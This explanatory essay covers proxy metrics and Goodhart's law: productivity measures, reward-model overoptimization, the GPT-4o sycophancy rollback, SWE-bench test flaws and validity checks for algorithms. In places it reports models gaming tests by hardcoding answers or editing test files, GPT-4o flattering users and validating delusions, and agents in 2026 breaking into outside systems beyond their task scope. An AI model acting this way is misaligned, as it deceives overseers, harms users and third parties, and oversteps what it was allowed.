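*The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, a 2021 paper by DORA co-founder Nicole Forsgren and colleagues, divides productivity into the five dimensions that SPACE stands for: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Forsgren and her colleagues advise companies to choose measures from at least three of these dimensions and to include at least one measure based on what developers themselves report. A company that tracks only tokens, lines of code and pull requests is using three measures from a single dimension, activity.

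A company using SPACE would ask whether reviewers are overloaded or engineers are exhausted, which logs of code changes don't record. However, staff may give cheerful answers if they think their manager will see the answers, or gloomy ones if they want a bigger budget. METR's first trial shows that even honest answers about speed can be badly wrong. A company that combines the dimensions into one score also has to decide how much weight to give collaboration relative to releases, a problem Ridgway described in 1956.

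Amazon now looks at what it calls "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to software in use, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. This measure is much closer to the goal than token counts, but a team could still launch features that nobody wants. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April, and its chief operating officer said the company struggled to connect higher token use with better features for customers.

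## Reward scores in the training of language models

A score affects a language model in training more directly than the rankings of token use affected employees at Amazon and Meta, who could ignore them. After each batch of replies, software adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This method is called *reinforcement learning*, and the score is called the *reward*. Companies want correct and helpful replies, but no program can measure that in general, so they use a proxy. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, because a change to the rewards had helped make the chatbot flatter users.

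### Learned rewards and automatic tests

For open-ended conversation, companies usually learn the reward from people's choices. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each reply a score that predicts those choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

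If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If it scores two points higher, the chance is 88 per cent. The reward model can then score millions of replies without a person reading them.

The reward model may predict people's choices badly, especially for replies unlike any in the comparisons. People can also pick the wrong reply, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce the mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

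For programming and mathematics, companies can check answers automatically. They run the model's program against a set of tests and give a reward if it passes. This avoids the errors of a reward model, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Suppose the task is to identify leap years and the tests use 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three, but it also accepts 2100, which is not a leap year.

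A model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can make an honest mistake in the program. It can also exploit the tests, for example by storing the expected answers in the program or by changing the file that contains the tests. If such a trick earns the reward, training makes the model more likely to use it again.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the failed update. The company combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

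Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A made-up example shows how small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a main score and an approval score. An honest reply gets 0.8 for the main score and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9:

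| Weight on approval | Total for honest reply | Total for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| 35% | 0.695 | 0.705 |

If the weight starts at 25 per cent, engineers could separately test two changes that each add five percentage points and find that the honest reply still scores higher in both tests. With both changes in place, the flattering reply scores higher, and training then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation.

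Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of other users, and people seemed to like the update. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

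The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation of the episode. Users returned more often to the version that won the A/B tests, known internally as HH. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI, however, states that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both the company trusted favourable numbers over its testers' judgement.

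The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked a reply at the time. A hospital that checked predicted costs against actual costs would have made a similar mistake. The testers judged the replies by a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

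OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it gives no results for the same update without the thumbs-up reward. The reward probably contributed to the problem, but how much is unknown. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The update cannot account for all the harm linked to the chatbot's agreeableness, because worrying emails from users had already started reaching OpenAI's leaders in March, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), and the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic at times.

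OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block releases based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. This last promise is the hardest to keep, because a manager has to hold back a version that users appear to prefer when a few colleagues are uneasy about it.

### When a higher score means a worse reply

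In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this kind of failure in the laboratory. They wanted to know how far engineers can push a model towards a high reward before its replies get worse. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated this "gold" model's score as the true reward. The gold model compared pairs of replies, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxies.

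They raised the proxy score in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n replies to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had moved the model's behaviour from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of different replies before and after. They defined the distance d as its square root. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

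d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The true reward, R, followed a simple curve for best-of-n:

R = d(a − bd)

Here a sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly it bends downwards. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero, the average for the starting model, at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5 and the true reward is back to zero at d = 10:

| Replies to choose from | Distance d | True reward R |
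|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

With these numbers, best-of-n would be quite safe in practice, because nobody could select from 200 billion replies. A worse proxy has a larger b, and with b = 0.25 the true reward would peak at d = 2, after only about 150 replies, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning can also take a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does.

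The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to the data they used to choose it. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b log d), which bends down more gradually.

Larger reward models had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, although fewer than about 2,000 were almost useless. Making the language model larger did not make the problem noticeably worse. Engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, and it did not raise the true reward at any given distance from the starting point.

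Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better in all the comparisons, a reward model may learn that length is good. Selection then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and at those lengths the extra words no longer help. Random noise like that in the employment office example cannot explain the downturn, because when the noise is normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected value of the goal.

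Companies can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, and the curve used for reinforcement learning also fit these results well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the training exploited.

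The 2022 experiment used models from the GPT-3 generation, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. It also treated the gold model's score as correct by definition, which left out any gap between what people choose and what they really want. The GPT-4o update failed largely because of that gap. The thumbs-up ratings accurately recorded what users liked, and training on them led the model to flatter users.

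### Light and heavy tails

Whether hard selection does harm depends a great deal on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which has a *light tail*, an error more than three standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 740 draws, and one more than six above occurs about once in a billion. Large errors remain fairly common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as a power law in which doubling the size of an error makes it only eight times rarer.

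Suppose one reply in 100,000 triggers a fault in the reward model that adds 100 points to the reply's score, while all other differences between replies amount to a few points. In best-of-10 selection, the chance that such a reply wins is about 1 in 10,000. With 100,000 replies the chance is 63 per cent, and with a million such a reply is almost certain to win. If the fault is unrelated to quality, the winner will be an average reply, and choosing from ten would have given a better result.

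El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several distributions when the discrepancy is independent of the goal:

| Goal | Discrepancy | Expected goal as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |

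When errors follow a power law, the goal and the score can become negatively correlated among the top candidates. A candidate with a low goal value needs a slightly larger error to reach a high score than one with a high goal value, and the larger the error a candidate needs, the further it is likely to overshoot. For one such distribution, candidates that score above 10 average 16.7 if their goal value is 0 and 16.0 if it is 1, so picking the very highest scores favours the worse candidates.

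A high overall correlation between proxy and goal gives little protection. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for heavy tails, selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can already be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The proxy was the user's predicted satisfaction, which was accurate except that it underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest predicted satisfaction produced less than 2 per cent as much actual satisfaction as the best version. OpenAI described a similar oversight in its first statement on GPT-4o, saying it had not fully considered how people's interactions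 with ChatGPT change over time.

These results mostly assume that the size of the error has nothing to do with the goal. This is often unrealistic, since a flattering reply may be both worse than average and overrated by users. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, then for high thresholds m

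expected goal, given a score above m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

In this formula, a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy, and c is their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 when c is zero, 0.62 when c is 0.3 and 0.78 when c is −0.3. This dependence changes how much the goal improves under harder selection, but the goal still improves.

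When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the goal, selecting for very high scores can drive the expected goal towards its worst possible value. In one example, the goal is never below zero and averages 1, every error is at least 1, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is small. The expected goal then approaches zero as the score threshold rises. If doubling the size of an error makes it four times rarer, candidates with scores above 100 have an expected goal of about 0.0001. The figure drops to about 0.000001 if doubling the size makes an error eight times rarer. At thresholds this high, the lighter of the two heavy tails lowers the expected goal more, the reverse of what one would expect from the results for independent errors.

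Although the example is artificial, it shows that an engineer cannot judge how dangerous a proxy is from the size of its errors alone. The engineer also needs to know which replies benefit from the errors. OpenAI's testers had some of this information about GPT-4o because they had read its replies.

### Stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, a company would have trouble stopping training near the peak, because it sees only the proxy, which keeps rising. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using small artificial worlds, such as a grid that a program has to cross, where they knew the true reward exactly.

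The researchers first measured how often the true reward fell during training. They scaled it so that the worst possible behaviour scored 0 and the best scored 1, then subtracted its value once training had maximised the proxy from its peak during training. They called the difference the *normalised drop height*. A true reward that peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.6 has a drop height of 0.2. The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The researchers generated the rewards at random, so this proportion may not apply to the rewards that companies use.

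The geometric explanation compares training to a person in a fenced field who wants to get as far north as possible but follows a compass that points north-east. At first, every step also takes them north. Then they reach a fence that runs two metres east for every metre south. Following it eastwards still makes progress towards the north-east, so they carry on, even though they are now moving south. The field represents all possible behaviour in the artificial world, and the fence represents its limits. A proxy that points in roughly the right direction can still lead the wrong way once training has used up the easy improvements.

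The walker cannot tell which way is north but can notice that progress has slowed. In the open field, each metre walked is a metre of progress towards the north-east. Along the fence it is only 0.32 metres. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training can avoid any drop by stopping as soon as

progress per step / greatest possible progress per step < sin θ

where θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true goal. North and north-east are 45 degrees apart, and sin 45° is 0.71, so the walker should stop at the fence.

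The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to be safe for every goal within the angle. A walker whose real goal was due east, also 45 degrees from north-east, should have continued along the fence, but the rule stops that walker too. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on θ, and a company that underestimates the angle can lose as much as if it had no rule. The method suits cases where a drop would be much worse than a missed improvement.

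A more recent study approaches the question through the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate ceiling on how much the true reward can improve:

greatest gain ≈ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

K is the KL divergence from the starting model (d² in the earlier notation), M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true reward. Moving further from the starting model allows a larger gain until K reaches log(pM). Beyond that point, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and moving further only adds risk.

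Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which is 500 times as many, raises log(pM) from 6.4 to 12.6. A company could then let the model move about twice as far, measured by K, but the upper limit on the gain would rise by only 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. Their formula accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in peak rewards in almost every setting. With the smallest proxy, a formula without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people. They selected among existing replies instead of training a new model. Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain but does not predict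 how far the true reward falls when a company goes past it.

### Code that passes the tests

Companies also use automatic tests to compare finished models. One widely used set, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model gets the program and a description of the problem, and writes a correction, known as a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the project's own correction, to see whether the patch fixes the problem, and tests that already passed, to see whether it has broken anything.

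Maintainers of software projects expect more from a patch than passing tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. Some patches that passed the tests did not solve the problem, and others broke unrelated code. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which makes a program harder to maintain.

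Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so that a model with 34 per cent approval would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

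The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because human developers can normally revise a patch after reviewers comment, but the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better anyway. The gap helps explain why AI could solve about half of the benchmark in early 2025 yet slowed experienced developers in METR's trial.

The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why. OpenAI examined the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed. Published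 problems and solutions had also entered the data that companies train models on.

With this many faulty tests, a high score is hard to interpret. If no correct solution could pass on the faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84 per cent. Some correct solutions probably do pass, so the real limit is higher, but nobody can determine it from the scores. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. Beyond some point, a model can raise its score more by reproducing remembered solutions than by programming better.

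A benchmark with these errors still showed that models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models with similar scores. Using it as a reward would be riskier still, because training would favour any patch that passes, including those that maintainers would reject.

### Narrow metrics and recent misbehaviour

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 essay in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames the way companies train their models. He argues that reinforcement learning relentlessly optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, and that this produces cheating, overconfidence and sycophancy. He sees the models as powerful but poorly controlled, whereas the more common view, as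 he describes it, is that they have minds of their own and want to take control.

Some of the evidence fits his account well. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of OpenAI's agents noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its own models' break-ins to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. Rewarding models for finishing tasks, without penalising how they finish them, could well produce this behaviour. OpenAI also made GPT-4o behave worse by changing its rewards, in an update that did not greatly improve the model's abilities.

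But the same evidence supports other explanations. The agent's remark about its peers suggests that it was copying other agents, which might happen whatever the reward. The tests were also badly set up. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. A more careful set-up would have prevented the damage without changing that tendency.

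Acemoglu's explanation is also more compatible with the fear of losing control than he suggests. A model that breaks rules to get a high score becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if it does not have the goal of taking over. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if they were better trained and monitored, but better training and monitoring are what people who worry about control are asking for.

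He claims more specifically that companies keep readjusting one large model for many different tasks, and that each round may distort what the model learned before. He calls the result a brittle house of cards, but admits that nobody can be sure, because the models are so complex and opaque. The code reviews give this claim little support. Among the Anthropic models that METR compared, later ones mostly did better both on the tests and with maintainers, though this covers only one kind of work. A company could test the claim more directly by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks, training one of them on law and mathematics as well, and comparing how often each one cheats.

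Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics and models that each specialise in a narrow field. Specialisation would limit the damage from a wrong reward, since a model used only for legal work could not spread a bad habit to medical advice, but it would not correct the reward itself. Fixing one bug in one program is about as narrow as a task can be, yet maintainers would still have rejected many of the patches that passed the automatic tests.

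## Testing whether a metric measures what it is meant to

The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches found faults that automatic tests had missed, because they judged the code by what a software project needs. Social scientists have more general ways of comparing a measure with what it represents. They use *construct* to mean something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, teaching ability or need for health care. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures its intended construct.

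Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply this idea to algorithmic systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They distinguish validity from *reliability*, which means getting similar results when the construct has not changed. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score was unreliable. A reliable measure can still be invalid. The level transmitter at Texas City gave steady readings, but they followed the liquid's temperature instead of its depth.

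### The parts of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts, of which these five are the most useful for judging a proxy:

| Part | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | A clear definition of the construct and knowledge of how people produce the data |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | A second measure of the same people |
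| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Measures of the other things it might be picking up |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Independent outcomes or characteristics |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Evidence on decisions and their effects, by group |

The other two are face validity, which is whether the results look plausible, and hypothesis validity, which overlaps with predictive validity. All seven are matters of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies much the same list to language models that judge other models' answers.

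Checking a metric's content depends more on reasoning than on statistics. Income is a common proxy for a person's social and economic position, but it leaves out wealth, education and occupation. A wealthy artist who earns little would rank far too low by income alone.

Convergent validity can give false reassurance. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but any error in the arrest records would affect all of them. The second measure therefore needs different weaknesses from the first. In another of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, a teacher called Sarah Wysocki received a low score based on pupils' test results despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. That disagreement is informative because the reviewers did not rely on those results.

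Researchers can sometimes test a metric by building cases for which they already know the right answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 186 job descriptions to generate pairs of résumés. In some pairs, one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications and more, so a valid screener should always choose that applicant. In others, the applicants had the same qualifications but different names or other signs of race and gender, so a valid screener should decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked the better applicant in 96 per cent of the unequal pairs. Many of the models tested had trouble treating equally qualified applicants as equal, and some favoured Black and female applicants for software engineering jobs. A valid screener should do well on both kinds of pair, but doing well doesn't prove that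 a screener is valid, because real applicants rarely differ so neatly.

The consequences of using a metric are the hardest part to check in advance. When some districts dismissed teachers over low scores, schools responded by manipulating the scores and teaching to the test, and nobody could have found these effects in the test results alone.

### Whether validity tests would have approved cost

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a measure of health need, but this is true only of a narrow test. Cost fails several parts of the broader test that Jacobs and Wallach describe. It lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as illness. It also lacks predictive validity because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Forecasting cost itself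 accurately does not count towards predictive validity in this sense.

Jacobs and Wallach also see a failure of discriminant validity, because only 18 per cent of the patients the algorithm identified were Black. That share is weak evidence without a comparison of how ill the patients were.

The objection is more convincing as a description of what companies did. Jacobs and Wallach applied their checks after the bias was known, whereas a company would have had to think of comparing the scores with patients' health before then.

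*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* also argues that construct validity does not cover whether the construct is the right target. In care management, for example, the right target may be benefit instead of need. Jacobs and Wallach's version of construct validity partly addresses this gap, because checking the consequences could reveal that the programme was helping few of the people it enrolled.

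### Measuring the goal in a random sample

The simplest check is to measure the goal directly in a small random sample, even if this is expensive, and compare the results with the proxy. Some check of this kind is necessary. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) constructs two situations in which the proxy scores look identical but a different option is better in each, so no method that uses only the scores can reliably pick the better option in both.

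The sample can also correct the proxy. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, a description of software that Meta uses to check its proxies, give the formula:

corrected estimate = proxy for everyone + (true value in sample − proxy in sample)

Suppose software estimates from medical records that 20 per cent of a hospital's 50,000 patients have depression. Clinicians interview 400 patients chosen at random and find depression in 26 per cent of them, while the software flags 21 per cent of the same 400. The corrected estimate is 20 + (26 − 21) = 25 per cent.

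The software remains useful despite its errors. If it misses 8 per cent of the patients in the sample and wrongly flags 3 per cent, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.3 from the interviews alone.

The correction works only if the sample represents the whole population. Meta wanted to know how common scam accounts were on a messaging platform, but its experts had mostly reviewed accounts from a queue of suspicious ones. They judged 31.9 per cent of the accounts they reviewed to be scams. When Darmon and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of account that the queue underrepresented, the estimate fell to 3.0 per cent. Without this reweighting, the formula gave an estimate of 10.7 per cent for one proxy. The 3.0 per cent estimate was still uncertain because it depended heavily on a few types of account. Meta altered the published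 figures to protect confidential data but kept their relative sizes.

Selective checking can mislead even when every check is correct. Suppose true outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and the proxy tracks them well. Auditors who check almost only cases with proxy scores in the top half will find an average near 0.75. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* proves a result of this kind. Auditors can correct the bias by recording each case's chance of selection and weighting its result by the inverse of that chance.

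Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a set of postings in which 13 per cent belong to the category of interest and the software misses 55 per cent of those. A random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 misses (250 × 0.13 × 0.55), or fewer than two per group on average if divided among ten groups. Auditors can instead sample more heavily where they expect misses, provided they know the selection rates.

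According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the US tax authority, the IRS, checked 71,900 returns from 2010 to 2014 line by line, choosing them at random within categories of taxpayer. It also made about 791,900 ordinary audits for 2014, but it had selected those returns because they looked risky. Like police records from heavily patrolled districts, the ordinary audits provide little information about the cases nobody examined.

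Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it selected returns without knowing race. To look for the cause, they used random audits of a sample of taxpayers as an "oracle", according to Stanford HAI (2023). These audits showed how much tax each person in the sample had underreported, which ordinary audits could not show for the whole population.

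Comparing a proxy with the real outcome can also show which decisions the proxy is good enough for. A team at Meta had to wait at least 60 days to learn whether a product change affected unpaid bills, so it built a model to forecast the result. Darmon and colleagues checked the forecasts against the eventual outcomes in 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 23 of them, but its forecasts of the size were too imprecise to rely on. Meta now uses the model to decide whether to go ahead with a change, and waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact effect.

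Even an expensive audit cannot measure some goals. To measure how much an employment office helps its visitors, the agency would have to offer help at random and compare the people who received it with those who did not.

### Testing for the wrong target

Analysts who cannot fully measure a goal can still check whether an algorithm is predicting something it shouldn't. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) provides a statistical test for this property, called discriminant validity. For example, a law school may want to admit applicants who will succeed. It cannot fully measure success, but it can name acceptable proxies, such as grades, and characteristics the algorithm must not predict, such as race. A valid algorithm may still predict race slightly if race is correlated with grades, so the test requires only that it predict grades better than race.

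The test has four steps:

1. Choose at least one acceptable outcome and one forbidden outcome, each with a yes-or-no answer.
2. Use separate data to convert the algorithm's score into a probability of each outcome. This is the calibration step.
3. For each person, calculate the *loss* for each outcome, for example the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no).
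4. Subtract the acceptable loss from the forbidden loss, and test whether the differences tend to be positive.

In the invented example below, half of the eight applicants are women and the score contains no information about gender. The calibrated probability that an applicant is a woman is therefore 0.5 for everyone, and the loss is always 0.25.

| Applicant | Probability of good grades | Good grades? | Loss for grades | Loss for gender | Difference |
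|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.6 | No | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| E | 0.4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| F | 0.3 | No | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| G | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| H | 0.1 | No | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The average loss is 0.125 for grades and 0.25 for gender. Coston uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the positive ranks with the negative ones. Only the two smallest differences are negative. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a result at least this favourable would occur in 4 of the 256 possible combinations of signs, or 1.6 per cent of the time, so the algorithm passes at the usual 5 per cent level.

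When several outcomes are acceptable, the analyst ranks all the losses for each person and checks whether the forbidden outcome tends to be among the worst predicted.

Coston tried this on American law school data. The algorithm used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was added as a fourth outcome, it was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7 per cent of students and the best predicted for only 2.4 per cent, so the algorithm passed. When race was the fourth outcome instead, it was the best predicted for 91 per cent of students, and the algorithm did not pass. A version that Coston trained to hide race did not pass either.

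Failing the test is inconclusive because the test limits only the chance that an invalid algorithm passes. A valid algorithm may fail because the sample is too small. Coston advises collecting more data and, if the algorithm still does not pass, reconsidering what it predicts. She warns against adjusting it repeatedly until it passes.

An algorithm can also fail because the outcome is lopsided. Suppose seven of the eight applicants in the example grew up in the same state, and the score contains no information about where they grew up. The calibrated probability is then 0.875 for everyone, and the average loss is 0.109. That is lower than the loss for grades, so the algorithm still cannot pass.

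This affects the law school result, because 93 per cent of the students were White. Predicting a 93 per cent chance for everyone would give an average squared loss of 0.065, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split outcome such as above-median grades. Coston argues that calibration prevents differences in group size from distorting the comparison. Calibration does prevent one error, since without it the algorithm would have appeared to pass on race, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a lopsided outcome.

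In her own test on family income, about 8 per cent of applicants were in the highest income category. The algorithm scored a randomly chosen applicant from that category higher than one from the rest only 54 per cent of the time. Although this was barely better than a coin toss, the algorithm still did not pass the test.

The same kind of comparison, which does not depend on group sizes, supports the concern about race in the original algorithm. The algorithm scored a random White student above a random non-White student 89 per cent of the time, but it scored a student with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63 per cent of the time. In the version trained to hide race, the figure for race fell to 64 per cent, within the range of 60 to 65 per cent for the acceptable outcomes. That version's failure may therefore have more to do with the lopsided data. Dividing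 each loss by the loss from a constant prediction would make the test fairer.

Coston also tested COMPAS, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. COMPAS did not pass when the forbidden outcome was being under 25, so the test could not rule out that the score mainly identifies young defendants. Imbalanced data may have contributed here too, since even in the highest-scoring quarter only 31 per cent of defendants were under 25. With race as the forbidden outcome, COMPAS narrowly failed in the main analysis, with a P-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. The paper's appendix reports a clear pass for the same comparison, so the result is unsettled.

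Even if COMPAS clearly passed the test, that would not show that it predicts crime, because re-arrest also depends on where police patrol and whom they stop. The result also would not cover defendants who stayed in jail, because they are missing from the data. The test assumes that the chosen outcomes are acceptable, so a hospital that chose cost could not use it to find out whether cost represents need.

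### Comparing labels with AEquity

AEquity, the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, helps developers choose a label before they build an algorithm, whereas Coston's test examines a finished one. For each candidate label, AEquity compares how readily a program learns the patterns in different groups' records.

For each label, researchers divide patients into high and low risk. Within each racial group, they train an *autoencoder*, a program that compresses records and then tries to reconstruct them. They estimate how many records it needs from how quickly its errors shrink as it receives more. AEquity reports this number as a base-2 logarithm, so a difference of 1 means that one group needs twice as many records as the other. A large difference suggests that the label selects different kinds of patients in the two groups.

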